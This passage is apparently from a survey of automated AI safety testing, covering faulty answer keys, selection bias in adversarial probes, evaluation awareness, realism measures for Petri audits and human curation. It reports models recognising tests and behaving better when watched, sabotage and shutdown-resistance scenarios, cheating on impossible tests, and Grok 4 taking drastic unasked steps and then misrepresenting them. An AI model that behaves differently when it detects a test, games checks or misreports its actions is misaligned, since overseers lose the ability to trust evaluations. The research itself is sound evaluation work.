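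Limit testing, as the 2024 researchers call it, can expose an inverted answer key without human ratings. The tester tells a capable model to give the most power-seeking answer to every question, and then the least power-seeking one. If the questions and key are sound, the score should be close to 100% the first time and close to 0% the second. If the key is inverted, the two scores are swapped. If they barely differ, the questions are probably unclear or the model is refusing to answer. When they tried this with GPT-4o mini, the questions it got wrong were often mislabeled or confusing to the researchers too.

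Limit testing works only for tendencies. Telling a model to be as self-aware as possible won't teach it how it was built if it doesn't already know. Even for tendencies, limit testing shows only that the questions can detect an exaggerated, deliberate version of the trait. The altered models that Gupta and colleagues used with Bloom provide a similar check on whole conversations. If a model altered to have a trait scores about the same as the original on a scenario, a low score on that scenario is weak evidence that a model lacks the trait.

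### Asking a model whether the questions are good

The 2024 researchers also had GPT-4o mini grade the quality of all the questions from 1 to 10. The table compares its grades with the crowdworkers' ratings from the original study, which cover 13 of the 16 behaviours.

| Measure | Human-written questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that crowdworkers agreed with | 97% | 93% |
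| Relevance according to crowdworkers (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.13 |
| Quality according to GPT-4o mini (1 to 10) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

People preferred the human-written questions, and the model preferred the model-written ones. The researchers took the model's grades as one reason not to treat human-written questions as the standard. The original study has better evidence for that conclusion. In one category, the crowdworkers writing questions had apparently misunderstood their instructions, and raters scored the model-written questions almost twice as high for relevance.

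The grades don't show that model-written questions are more valid. The grading instructions reserved the highest marks for creative, realistic scenarios with sophisticated answers, which language models write fluently. The judge and generator came from different developers, which limits self-bias but not the preferences that models from different developers share.

The grades are also hard to reconcile with the inverted keys. Under the instructions, a relevant question with the wrong label should get a 3. If the judge had given a 3 to every question in two of the 16 model-written categories, the other 14 would have had to average about 8.8 for the overall average to be 8.1. Even the researchers' new questions averaged only 8.5, and that was after the researchers discarded everything below 7. Either the judge missed many of the inverted labels or the researchers had corrected the keys before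 grading.

The 8.5 average is partly circular, because removing the questions that a judge scored lowest always raises that judge's average. The new questions averaged 8.1 before the cut.

In an older experiment, *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024), eleven open models wrote two-option questions about cause and effect, such as what happened after someone tipped a bottle, and then each answered its own questions. The best of them, Llama 2 70B, chose the option it had marked as correct 86% of the time. But people accepted only 46% of its questions as valid, meaning that an expert and two crowdworkers all preferred the marked option.

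Even if Llama 2 70B agreed with itself on every valid question, it must have done so on about 74% of the invalid ones too, where guessing would give 50%. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem with wrong answer keys. Both checks ranked the eleven models in a similar order, so self-agreement may help a tester choose between generators, although it greatly overstated the share of good questions. Current models would probably do better on both measures, but a high rate of self-agreement still wouldn't show that their questions were valid.

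Checking someone else's questions is also hard for a model. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviewed 14 reports on software that finds or corrects flaws in multiple-choice questions. In a study of dental questions, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified. It caught all 7 duplicates, but only 1 of 23 off-topic flaws and 1 of 6 wrong or missing answers. Newer models probably find more, but a tester should still check separately whether a model can detect the faults that matter most.

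A high overall accuracy can hide this weakness. One tool in the review correctly judged whether a question had a particular flaw 94.1% of the time. Moore and Diana calculate that a tool that never reported a flaw would have been right 93.1% of the time, because most questions don't have most flaws.

A model that repairs flawed questions can also change what they test. In a pilot study with 20 economics questions, 17 of the revised versions were free of the listed flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. A tester who checked only for flaws would therefore have accepted at least three questions that no longer tested that content.

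### Models as trial respondents

Test developers usually try new questions on a sample of people before settling on a final version. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) examined whether a language model could replace those people. The study used 14 questions about computer and mobile-device skills from a Korean survey that 6,245 adults had answered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered the same questions in the role of 1,300 invented people with a matching mix of age, education, region and sex.

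The simulated answers were almost as consistent as the real ones on a standard measure of how well a person's answers go together (about 0.94, compared with 0.94 and 0.97 for real answers to the two parts of the survey). But the simulated people chose the lowest answer, "not at all", in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, while real people chose it in 21.5% of cases on the computer questions and 13.7% on the mobile ones.

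A developer who relied on the simulation would have merged the two lowest answers and added only harder computer questions. The human data supported keeping those answers separate and adding easier questions as well. More detailed descriptions helped little. Given a description of someone who had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest answer to 17% of the computer questions, compared with 78% for real people who reported the same.

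When Song and Hong used each set of answers to decide which individual questions needed review, the decisions largely agreed. The study therefore does not show that model respondents generally lead developers to select the wrong questions. It also covers only one survey and one model.

Adversarial probes are meant for language models, so trying them out on models tests the intended respondents rather than substitutes. The trial group can still lack extreme cases, as the simulated people did. If every model in the trial behaves well, a good probe for a rare and serious fault will look useless because no model fails it, and the tester may drop it. Including a model altered to have the fault reduces this risk. The Korean result applies more directly when a model stands in for people, for example by simulating a user or judging whether a scenario is believable.

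### Why keeping only successful probes collects faulty ones

Most search methods keep the probes that elicit the behaviour and discard the rest. This favours faulty probes, because the fault is often the reason a probe appears to work. If the answer key is inverted, every good answer counts as a failure. An ambiguous request may draw a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for the behaviour.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 items, of which 5% are faulty. The target fails on 60% of the faulty items and on 4% of the sound ones. That makes 300 failures on the 500 faulty items and 380 on the 9,500 sound ones. Of the 680 failures, 44% come from faulty items, even though only 5% of the original items were faulty. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items is faulty, and the target fails on faulty items at a rate $a$ and on sound ones at a rate $b$, the faulty share of the failures is

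$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

The problem grows as targets improve, as it does with a judge's false alarms, because a safer model may do no better on the faulty items. In the table, the 500 faulty items and their 60% failure rate stay fixed, and only the target's performance on sound items changes.

| Failure rate on sound items | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Faulty share of all failures |
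|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 300 | 24% |
| 4% | 380 | 300 | 44% |
| 1% | 95 | 300 | 76% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 300 | 97% |

The same generator can produce mostly real failures when the target model is weak and mostly false ones when it is strong. In the *Specification-Based Testing* study, 94% of the apparent failures were false, although the errors came from the automated judgments.

Requiring a probe to work on two targets doesn't solve this. If failures on the two targets were independent, 180 faulty items and about 15 sound ones would remain in the original example, so 92% would be faulty. In practice, sound probes that work on one model often work on another, which would lower this figure. But a faulty item can make every model fail, so repeated failure doesn't prove that an item is sound. Evolutionary search may add to the problem, since a faulty probe that survives can pass its fault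 on to new probes.

The tester has to read both the failures and some of the items the target passed, with the number of passed items set in the sampling plan. Reading all 680 failures and removing the 300 faulty ones leaves the 380 real failures, but it misses faulty items that make the target look safer than it is. For example, if an answer option carries a note not to pick it, the target is more likely to avoid that option, and an item it passes for this reason won't appear among the failures.

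### Exams made of questions that models got wrong

The makers of difficult exams for language models deliberately choose questions that models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe one such exam, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key is likely to pass such a filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

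In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the whole exam with some help from models. They accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes, repaired 1,143 (46%) and could not settle the remaining 689 (28%). The questions that were repaired or left unsettled did not necessarily have wrong answers, because the recorded faults included errors of notation and many of the unsettled questions needed specialist knowledge that the project lacked. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had been wrong.

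The filter probably did not cause all of these errors. Questions at the limits of expert knowledge are hard to check, so some would have been wrong anyway. Separating the two causes would require the error rate among the questions that the filter rejected.

The higher scores are also weaker evidence for the repairs than they seem. Zhai and colleagues compared the original answers with those of several models and let models suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but any repair that moves the answer key towards the models' answers will raise the models' scores, even if the repair is wrong.

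When models fail a question, that is a better reason to check it than to keep it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams with multiple-choice questions. The remaining questions with very low scores were difficult, depended on an image or referred to other questions.

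This kind of check will miss many faults. In one study that Moore and Diana review, a question was flagged for an ambiguity check when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key. This method caught only 35% of the defective questions, and just over half of the questions it flagged were defective.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests tasks that people find easy. It also selected questions that models failed, but its rule was much milder. Five models each made four attempts at a candidate question, and the question qualified if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. If every attempt at a sound question has a 3% chance of failing, the question qualifies about 46% of the time. A faulty question that models always fail is only about twice as likely to qualify, so this rule concentrates faults far less than one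 that requires every model to fail.

Each candidate also had to test a single ability and pass three yes-or-no checks. The task had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model had to look absurd. In all, 321 questions met these requirements. The finished exam has 136 families of four related questions.

The second requirement makes the answer key much easier to check, though none of these requirements is itself a direct check. Almost anyone can count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, but very few people can verify an answer in Humanity's Last Exam.

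The scores also suggest that few answer keys are wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A wrong key would normally lower all of their scores, so probably no more than about 2% of the 544 questions have one, unless the best model happens to make the same mistakes as the key. When every model scores poorly, the scores can't rule out a large number of wrong keys. The scores also don't measure how often models fail easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed.

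A low failure rate on adversarial probes similarly limits how many false failures faulty probes can have caused. If a target model fails on 2% of the probes, at most 2% of the probes can have produced a false failure, but those could account for every failure the tester found.

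## Checking whether the tested model can tell it is being tested

A probe with a clear question and a correct label can still mislead if the target recognises it as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A target that treats a probe as a likely test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also look less safe than it is if it does something harmful because it treats the situation as a simulation without real consequences.

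Suppose a target recognises 60% of the probes as tests, and fails on 2% of those and 10% of the ones it takes for real use. The tester would report a failure rate of 5.2%. If recognition is the only reason for the difference, the rate would be 10% without it. Dropping the recognised probes doesn't solve the problem, because extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, so the remaining probes would make a milder test.

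Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model had often stated that it was in a test. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variants even when it didn't say so. Another drawback of rephrasing, then, is that a target that recognises one version will probably recognise the rest.

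The problem of models recognising tests has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. The publication Transformer quoted Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had tested it, as saying that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

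### Cues in the task and cues in the surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between task cues and environment cues that can make a model aware it is being tested. A request to retrain a model to care less about its own survival, for example, is unusual however well the tester presents it. Environment cues come from poor simulation and are mostly avoidable. Souly and colleagues found that, without enough guidance, Petri's auditor may define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or play an unconvincing user.

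Researchers built a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and first used it to recreate tasks from real coding sessions at their institute. They then showed Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task instead offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the tests from real sessions, and often gave the high stakes as the reason. Better simulation had removed much of the evidence of testing from the environment, but an unusual task could still reveal the test.

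*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

Souly and colleagues argue that task cues may be less of a problem than environment cues, because the target's behaviour in a test is still representative if a real request of the same kind would also make it suspect a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) offers some support for this, finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered real conversations with harmful requests less realistic than real coding sessions. But when Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests, they voiced suspicion only about 1% of the time. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it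 could reason first. The two sets of requests differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures don't suggest that real use arouses as much suspicion as tests do.

### Measuring awareness

The simplest measure is how often the target mentions that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it, or mention it only in reasoning that the tester cannot read. GPT-5 never mentioned testing in the sabotage scenarios, but Souly and colleagues had no access to its full reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested.

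Petri's rollbacks can also hide awareness of being tested. If the auditor rolls back the conversation after the target writes that it may be in a test, a count based only on the final version misses that statement. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the final version, any version and the average over all versions.

Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives something closer to an upper bound on how often it would notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest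 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family.

The choice of real transcripts can distort this measure. In a second experiment, six models judged real transcripts that the same six had produced. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, and the model that produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A tester who compares probes with another model's real conversations may therefore partly measure a difference in style between the two models.

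Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look there for signs that it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it.

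The measure that most of the recent work on Petri uses is the realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues developed from the paired comparisons of Souly and colleagues. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a real one and ranks them by realism. After $N$ such comparisons, the win rate is

$$W = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic}}{N}$$

A test that the judge can't tell from real use should score about 50%. Kissane and colleagues preferred this measure to ratings of single transcripts because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

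### Removing the cues in Petri 2.0

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tried to reduce the environment cues in two ways. First, researchers revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing language that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and placing them later. Second, they added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back implausible ones to be rewritten. The classifier must not flag task cues, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, because these are often what the seed is meant to test.

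Anthropic tried both remedies on ten targets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. On Claude models, the median relative drop in voiced awareness was 21.7% with the revised seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. If the two remedies worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51%, so their effects overlap only slightly. Because these drops are relative, a target that voiced awareness in 40% of its audits would still do so in about 21% after a drop of 47.3%.

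The researchers had revised Petri by repeatedly checking how often target models voiced awareness of being tested, and this same measure improved. Anthropic expects unvoiced awareness to have fallen too, but says it has no concrete evidence of how much.

Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, especially when Anthropic combined the remedies. The transcripts suggested that this was because some targets missed the planted opportunities, which now came later and among mundane material. Suppose a target takes 20% of the opportunities it notices. If the share it notices falls from 90% to 60%, the reported rate falls from 18% to 12% with no change in how the target behaves. A tester who makes a scenario more realistic should therefore also record whether the target noticed the opportunity.

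### More human-like messages

Another possible giveaway is that a language model writes the user's messages. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a 2026 experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether more human-like messages would make audits more realistic. The researchers took real opening messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They showed many of these messages, each with a short description, to a base model (one without the usual training as an assistant). The model could then turn a new description into a similar message.

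Petri's auditor received this generator as a tool for five sycophancy scenarios, each audited ten times. The judge compared the audits with 25 real conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The win rate of the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the difference. The win rate of whole conversations did not improve.

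The judge's written reasoning helps to explain why. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the tool and 7% with it. But it continued to cite the harmful theme and the tidy story line, in which a supposed crisis develops step by step towards the point of the test. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited the harmful theme but rarely the tidy story line. Making the story line less tidy therefore looks like a better remedy than removing the harmful theme, which the tester can't do without changing what the audit tests. However, a model's stated reasons may not show what decided its choice, so this explanation needs a direct test.

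### Real material in coding audits

Borrowing from real use worked much better in coding audits. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug and the user had told it not to change the tests, but no correct code could pass one of them. With the library, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

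The contrast with the sycophancy audits makes sense because much of a coding session consists of files and tool definitions, which an auditor can copy, whereas the user's reactions over many turns shape an emotional conversation. The judge was much less likely to call the coding audits "too clean" when they used real material. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to track.

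The library included codebases that closely matched the five scenarios. With less relevant codebases, the audits were only slightly less realistic, but the auditor more often wrote its own code instead of using the library.

Real material helped much less when the task was suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to prevent the shutdown. With real material alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

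### How fragile the win rate is

The realism win rate is itself a model's judgement, and another experiment from 2026 shows that this judgement can depend on the order in which the model sees the transcripts. The researchers made ten Petri transcripts, half about resisting shutdown and half about tampering with monitoring. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compared each of them with ten real technical conversations, three times in each order. The Petri transcripts won more often when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

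Showing each pair in both orders balances this effect but does not make the measure reliable. When the judges rated the transcripts one at a time, no test scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, with the order balanced, the tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and about 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. It is unclear which method is better. Single ratings produce false alarms on real sessions, but they are closer to the situation of a target in a test, which sees only one conversation.

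These results matter for the 32.8%, because Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as their main judge. If a bias towards whatever comes second affected both versions of Petri equally, it would not by itself create the rise from 4.6%. The 32.8% itself is harder to trust. In a small pilot, the researchers who tested the measure gave Petri the same kind of real material for their own two scenarios, and Opus 4.5 identified the test in all 50 comparisons, even though the test always came second. A win rate therefore depends on the judge and the set of real conversations, and testers should not compare win rates from studies that used different ones.

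### Blueprints and extra computation

Two later approaches require less improvisation from the auditor. One is to write a detailed blueprint before the audit. In a 2026 case study, language models proposed scenarios, expanded each into a story of one or two pages, and turned the story into a plan that specified the auditor's role and the target's files, tools and standing instructions. A second model reviewed the drafts for coherence and realism. The auditor could then concentrate on running the audit.

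The researchers ran each of 16 code-sabotage scenarios five times with blueprints and five times with short seeds, using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the target. They found no clear sabotage in the 160 audits. The target voiced awareness of being tested in three audits with short seeds and in none with blueprints. This difference could be due to chance, since three such audits distributed at random would all be in the short-seed group about one time in eight. The case study did not measure win rates.

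The clearer benefit was consistency. With a blueprint, the five runs of a scenario had the same file structure and similar contents, whereas with a short seed the auditor invented a new environment each time, so the runs were more like five different tests on one topic. In the short-seed audits that the judge flagged, the auditor had often nudged the target towards sabotage, so they give little evidence of what the target would do by itself.

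The other approach spends more computation on each of the auditor's actions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls its method critique refinement. In the main version, the auditor drafts four candidates for its next action. A second copy of the target model criticises each draft for realism, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the better version. After two rounds, a knockout between the four results decides which one is sent to the target. The table shows the effect over about 149 seeds. "Concerning behaviour" is the judges' overall score for misaligned conduct.

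| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Up |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Up |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Down |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Up |

This method is circular. One model is the target, the critic, the selector and the judge of the win rate, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audits to what that model rates as realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also point out that a target could in principle collude with the copy that shapes its test, although they saw no sign of it. Voiced awareness of being tested, which other models scored, also fell, so the gain is probably not just an artefact.

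The audits also drifted from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73, because GPT-5.5 considered the seed's purpose in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still rose among the audits that stayed close to their seeds.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools were genuine. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but by no more than about 3 percentage points for the other four targets. Using real software did not reduce voiced awareness of being tested.

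Ordinary tasks didn't make the audits pass as real either. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best single method scored below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found that earlier Claude models were close to chance on a similar comparison. The studies used different sessions and prompts, but the difference in results suggests that newer models may notice environment cues that earlier ones missed.

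A tester could spend the same computation on longer audits instead. With 235 turns and permission to roll back, the auditor found more concerning behaviour than critique refinement, but its conversations were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. Longer audits therefore suit a search for failures, but realism matters more when a tester wants to rely on a target's good behaviour.

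### Whether less awareness means worse behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the target's awareness of being tested but not the probe itself. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. Almost all the models then voiced more awareness of being tested and showed less bias. The study takes this as evidence that hidden awareness had not been driving the results, because a model that already believed it was being tested should not have reacted to the note. But a model that only half suspected a test could still have reacted. The note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which may have worked as a request to be careful.

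Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested has often increased misbehaviour. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that misbehaviour reliably increased when they removed awareness from models' reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, but there were limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results.

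Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour, though. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. The researchers took several open models and strengthened or weakened their internal signals of awareness. Strengthening awareness raised the share of harmful tasks that QwQ carried out in realistic scenarios from 36% to 56%, while weakening it raised Qwen3's share from 20% to 42%. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore cannot tell whether its score is too high or too low.

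Making the probes more realistic has had equally mixed results. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an audit of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and the auditor nudged the agents less. In their own experiment, concerning behaviour rose for three target models and fell for GPT-5.5.

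These studies can't isolate the effect of awareness, because making a probe more realistic also changes it in other ways. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement made the audits less blunt and more gradual for every target. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The realistic audits no longer created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. Both changes in behaviour could have happened even if neither model had ever suspected a test.

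Testers can separate the two effects with the method of *Value Leakage*, running the same probes with and without a note that announces an evaluation. If the note changes the target's behaviour, the result depends on what the target believes about its situation, and testers should report this with the success rate. If the behaviour stays the same, either awareness makes no difference or the target had already recognised the test. Both explanations are possible even if the target rarely says it is being tested, so testers also need to know whether it can identify the probes when asked.

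## What human curation adds and how much is needed

People found several of the faults described so far only by reading the material. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with good diversity scores relied on a few tactics, and Petri's developers found that some targets had missed the opportunities planted for them. Curation is the human work on probes, from writing the first instruction to throwing out a bad item. It is slow and expensive, so testers need to know which parts a model could do and how much of the material people need to read.

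### Defining the behaviour

A generator can write thousands of probes about physical harm, but its output doesn't show whether physical harm was the right thing to test for or what should count as an instance of it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much these human decisions affect an automated test. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the kind of harm, the next narrowed it to loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific case. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 resulting instructions and tried them on five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, its method of refining attacks and the judge stayed the same throughout.

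The vaguest and the most specific instructions both led to higher success rates than those in between. Instructions with examples did better than those without, and instructions with an explicit definition of the harm did worse. The result for specificity is firmer because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differ in many other ways.

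A lower success rate is also no reason to leave out the definition, which may keep the generator's prompts focused on the intended harm. Beutel and colleagues' generators, by contrast, often produced prompts to draw any unsafe reply, whatever the assigned goal. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that testers should publish those instructions with the results.

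The people who write the definitions also have limits. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Some treated the work as exploration and others as classification, depending on their discipline. When thinking about risk, the practitioners tended to overlook who the user is and the context of the conversation.

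### Writing seeds

In January 2026, Anthropic described how its researchers write seeds for Petri. They spend most of their time making a long list of possible behaviours and scenarios, drawn from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They deliberately include implausible situations and behaviours that may matter only in more capable models. They then draft rough seeds, drop any that are redundant or unclear about what they measure, and try the rest on a few models. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet misbehave more readily, so they help show whether a seed can elicit the behaviour at all. Finally, the researchers read the transcripts and revise the seed wherever the auditor did something they had not intended.

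The last step requires knowing what the seed was meant to test. An auditor can produce a coherent conversation that tests something else, and a model checking the transcript would detect this only if someone had described the seed's purpose in enough detail. Vague seeds were a common cause of problems in Petri because the auditor filled the gaps with unrealistic details. Revising a seed therefore often meant adding background, which also made targets less likely to mention that they were in a test.

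A modest amount of writing produces a lot of test data. The researchers added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. With two auditors and three judges, these gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Any mistake in a seed, like its choice of subject, therefore affects two transcripts and six sets of scores per target. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary.

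### Designing the checks instead of doing them

People can also put their effort into designing a series of automatic checks. Perez and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2022 for Winogenerated, the enlarged version of the hand-written Winogender test of gender bias. Every sentence had to mention a person by occupation and a second person, and to contain exactly one pronoun, which had to refer to the first. The model could not reliably write such sentences when asked directly, so the researchers divided the task into stages:

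1. They took a list of occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and removed titles that were too general or had no figure for the share of women.
2. The model separated titles that covered several jobs, put the official names into everyday language and suggested a second person for each, such as a patient for a dentist. This left 299 occupations.
3. For each occupation, the model wrote a set of ten sentences 15 times over, which gave 150 candidates.
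4. A simple text search removed sentences with extra pronouns. The preference model then removed those with bad grammar or a pronoun that seemed to refer to the wrong person.
5. The ten sentences with the highest scores went into the test.

The pipeline therefore discarded about 14 of every 15 of its nearly 45,000 sentences. Crowdworkers found that the finished sentences met each of the main requirements at least 97% of the time. The researchers spent 40 hours on the pipeline, or less than 50 seconds per finished sentence, not counting the crowdworkers' time.

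The crowdworkers also found one bad title among the 299. The model had turned "Directors, religious activities and education" into "reporter". An error at this stage can spoil all ten sentences for the occupation, and it is hard to find later because a sentence about a reporter looks normal. Reading 299 short titles might take half an hour. In a staged pipeline, human review is usually most useful on the early outputs.

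This approach worked because the researchers could state the requirements exactly. A tester who wants probes for manipulation or flattery can automate checks on format and grammar, but has no equivalent of the pronoun rule for deciding whether a scenario tests for either.

### Reading, merging and rejecting

Reading transcripts can explain a score that would otherwise be misleading. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish ten models instructed to behave oddly from the same models without those instructions. It succeeded for nine. The tenth had been told to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, which explained why Bloom did not separate the two. When Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users in Petri, the transcripts showed that it repeatedly took drastic steps unasked and then misrepresented them when questioned,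 a description more useful to a developer than the score.

People who read the test items also notice faults that nobody has thought to write a check for. In some of Perez and colleagues' model-written questions, the answer options were only notes in capital letters about what each answer should mean. The preference model had not filtered them out. Once a person has seen one such item, a simple program can find the rest.

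Software can propose groups, which helps with naming techniques and merging copies. Perez and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten clusters of similar items, had a model name the clusters and plotted the result, which they found very useful for spotting a lack of variety. A person still has to decide whether two clusters on different topics use the same technique. A person can also add a new name when an attack fits none of the existing ones, whereas a model told to choose from a fixed list will probably pick the closest name.

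Rejecting items and writing new ones have different effects on a test. If a curator accepts probe $x$ with probability $a(x)$, the chance of finding $x$ in the curated set changes from $q(x)$ to

$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y q(y)\,a(y)}$$

If the generator never writes a probe $x$, then $q(x)$ is zero, and selecting among its outputs can't change that. A curator can reject probes to remove faults and correct the balance between topics, but only a new seed or a revised probe can add what the generator left out.

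### Calibrating the judge

Human labels also show how far to trust a judge model. The comparison of Bloom's judges used 40 hand-labelled transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' failures, which probably helped both. Other models might do better with instructions refined for them.

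With only 40 transcripts, the correlations are quite uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.75 to 0.92 for the best judge and 0.57 to 0.86 for the next. Both judges scored the same transcripts, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest. But each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, so a judge could be useless on one of the 12 behaviours and still have a high correlation overall.

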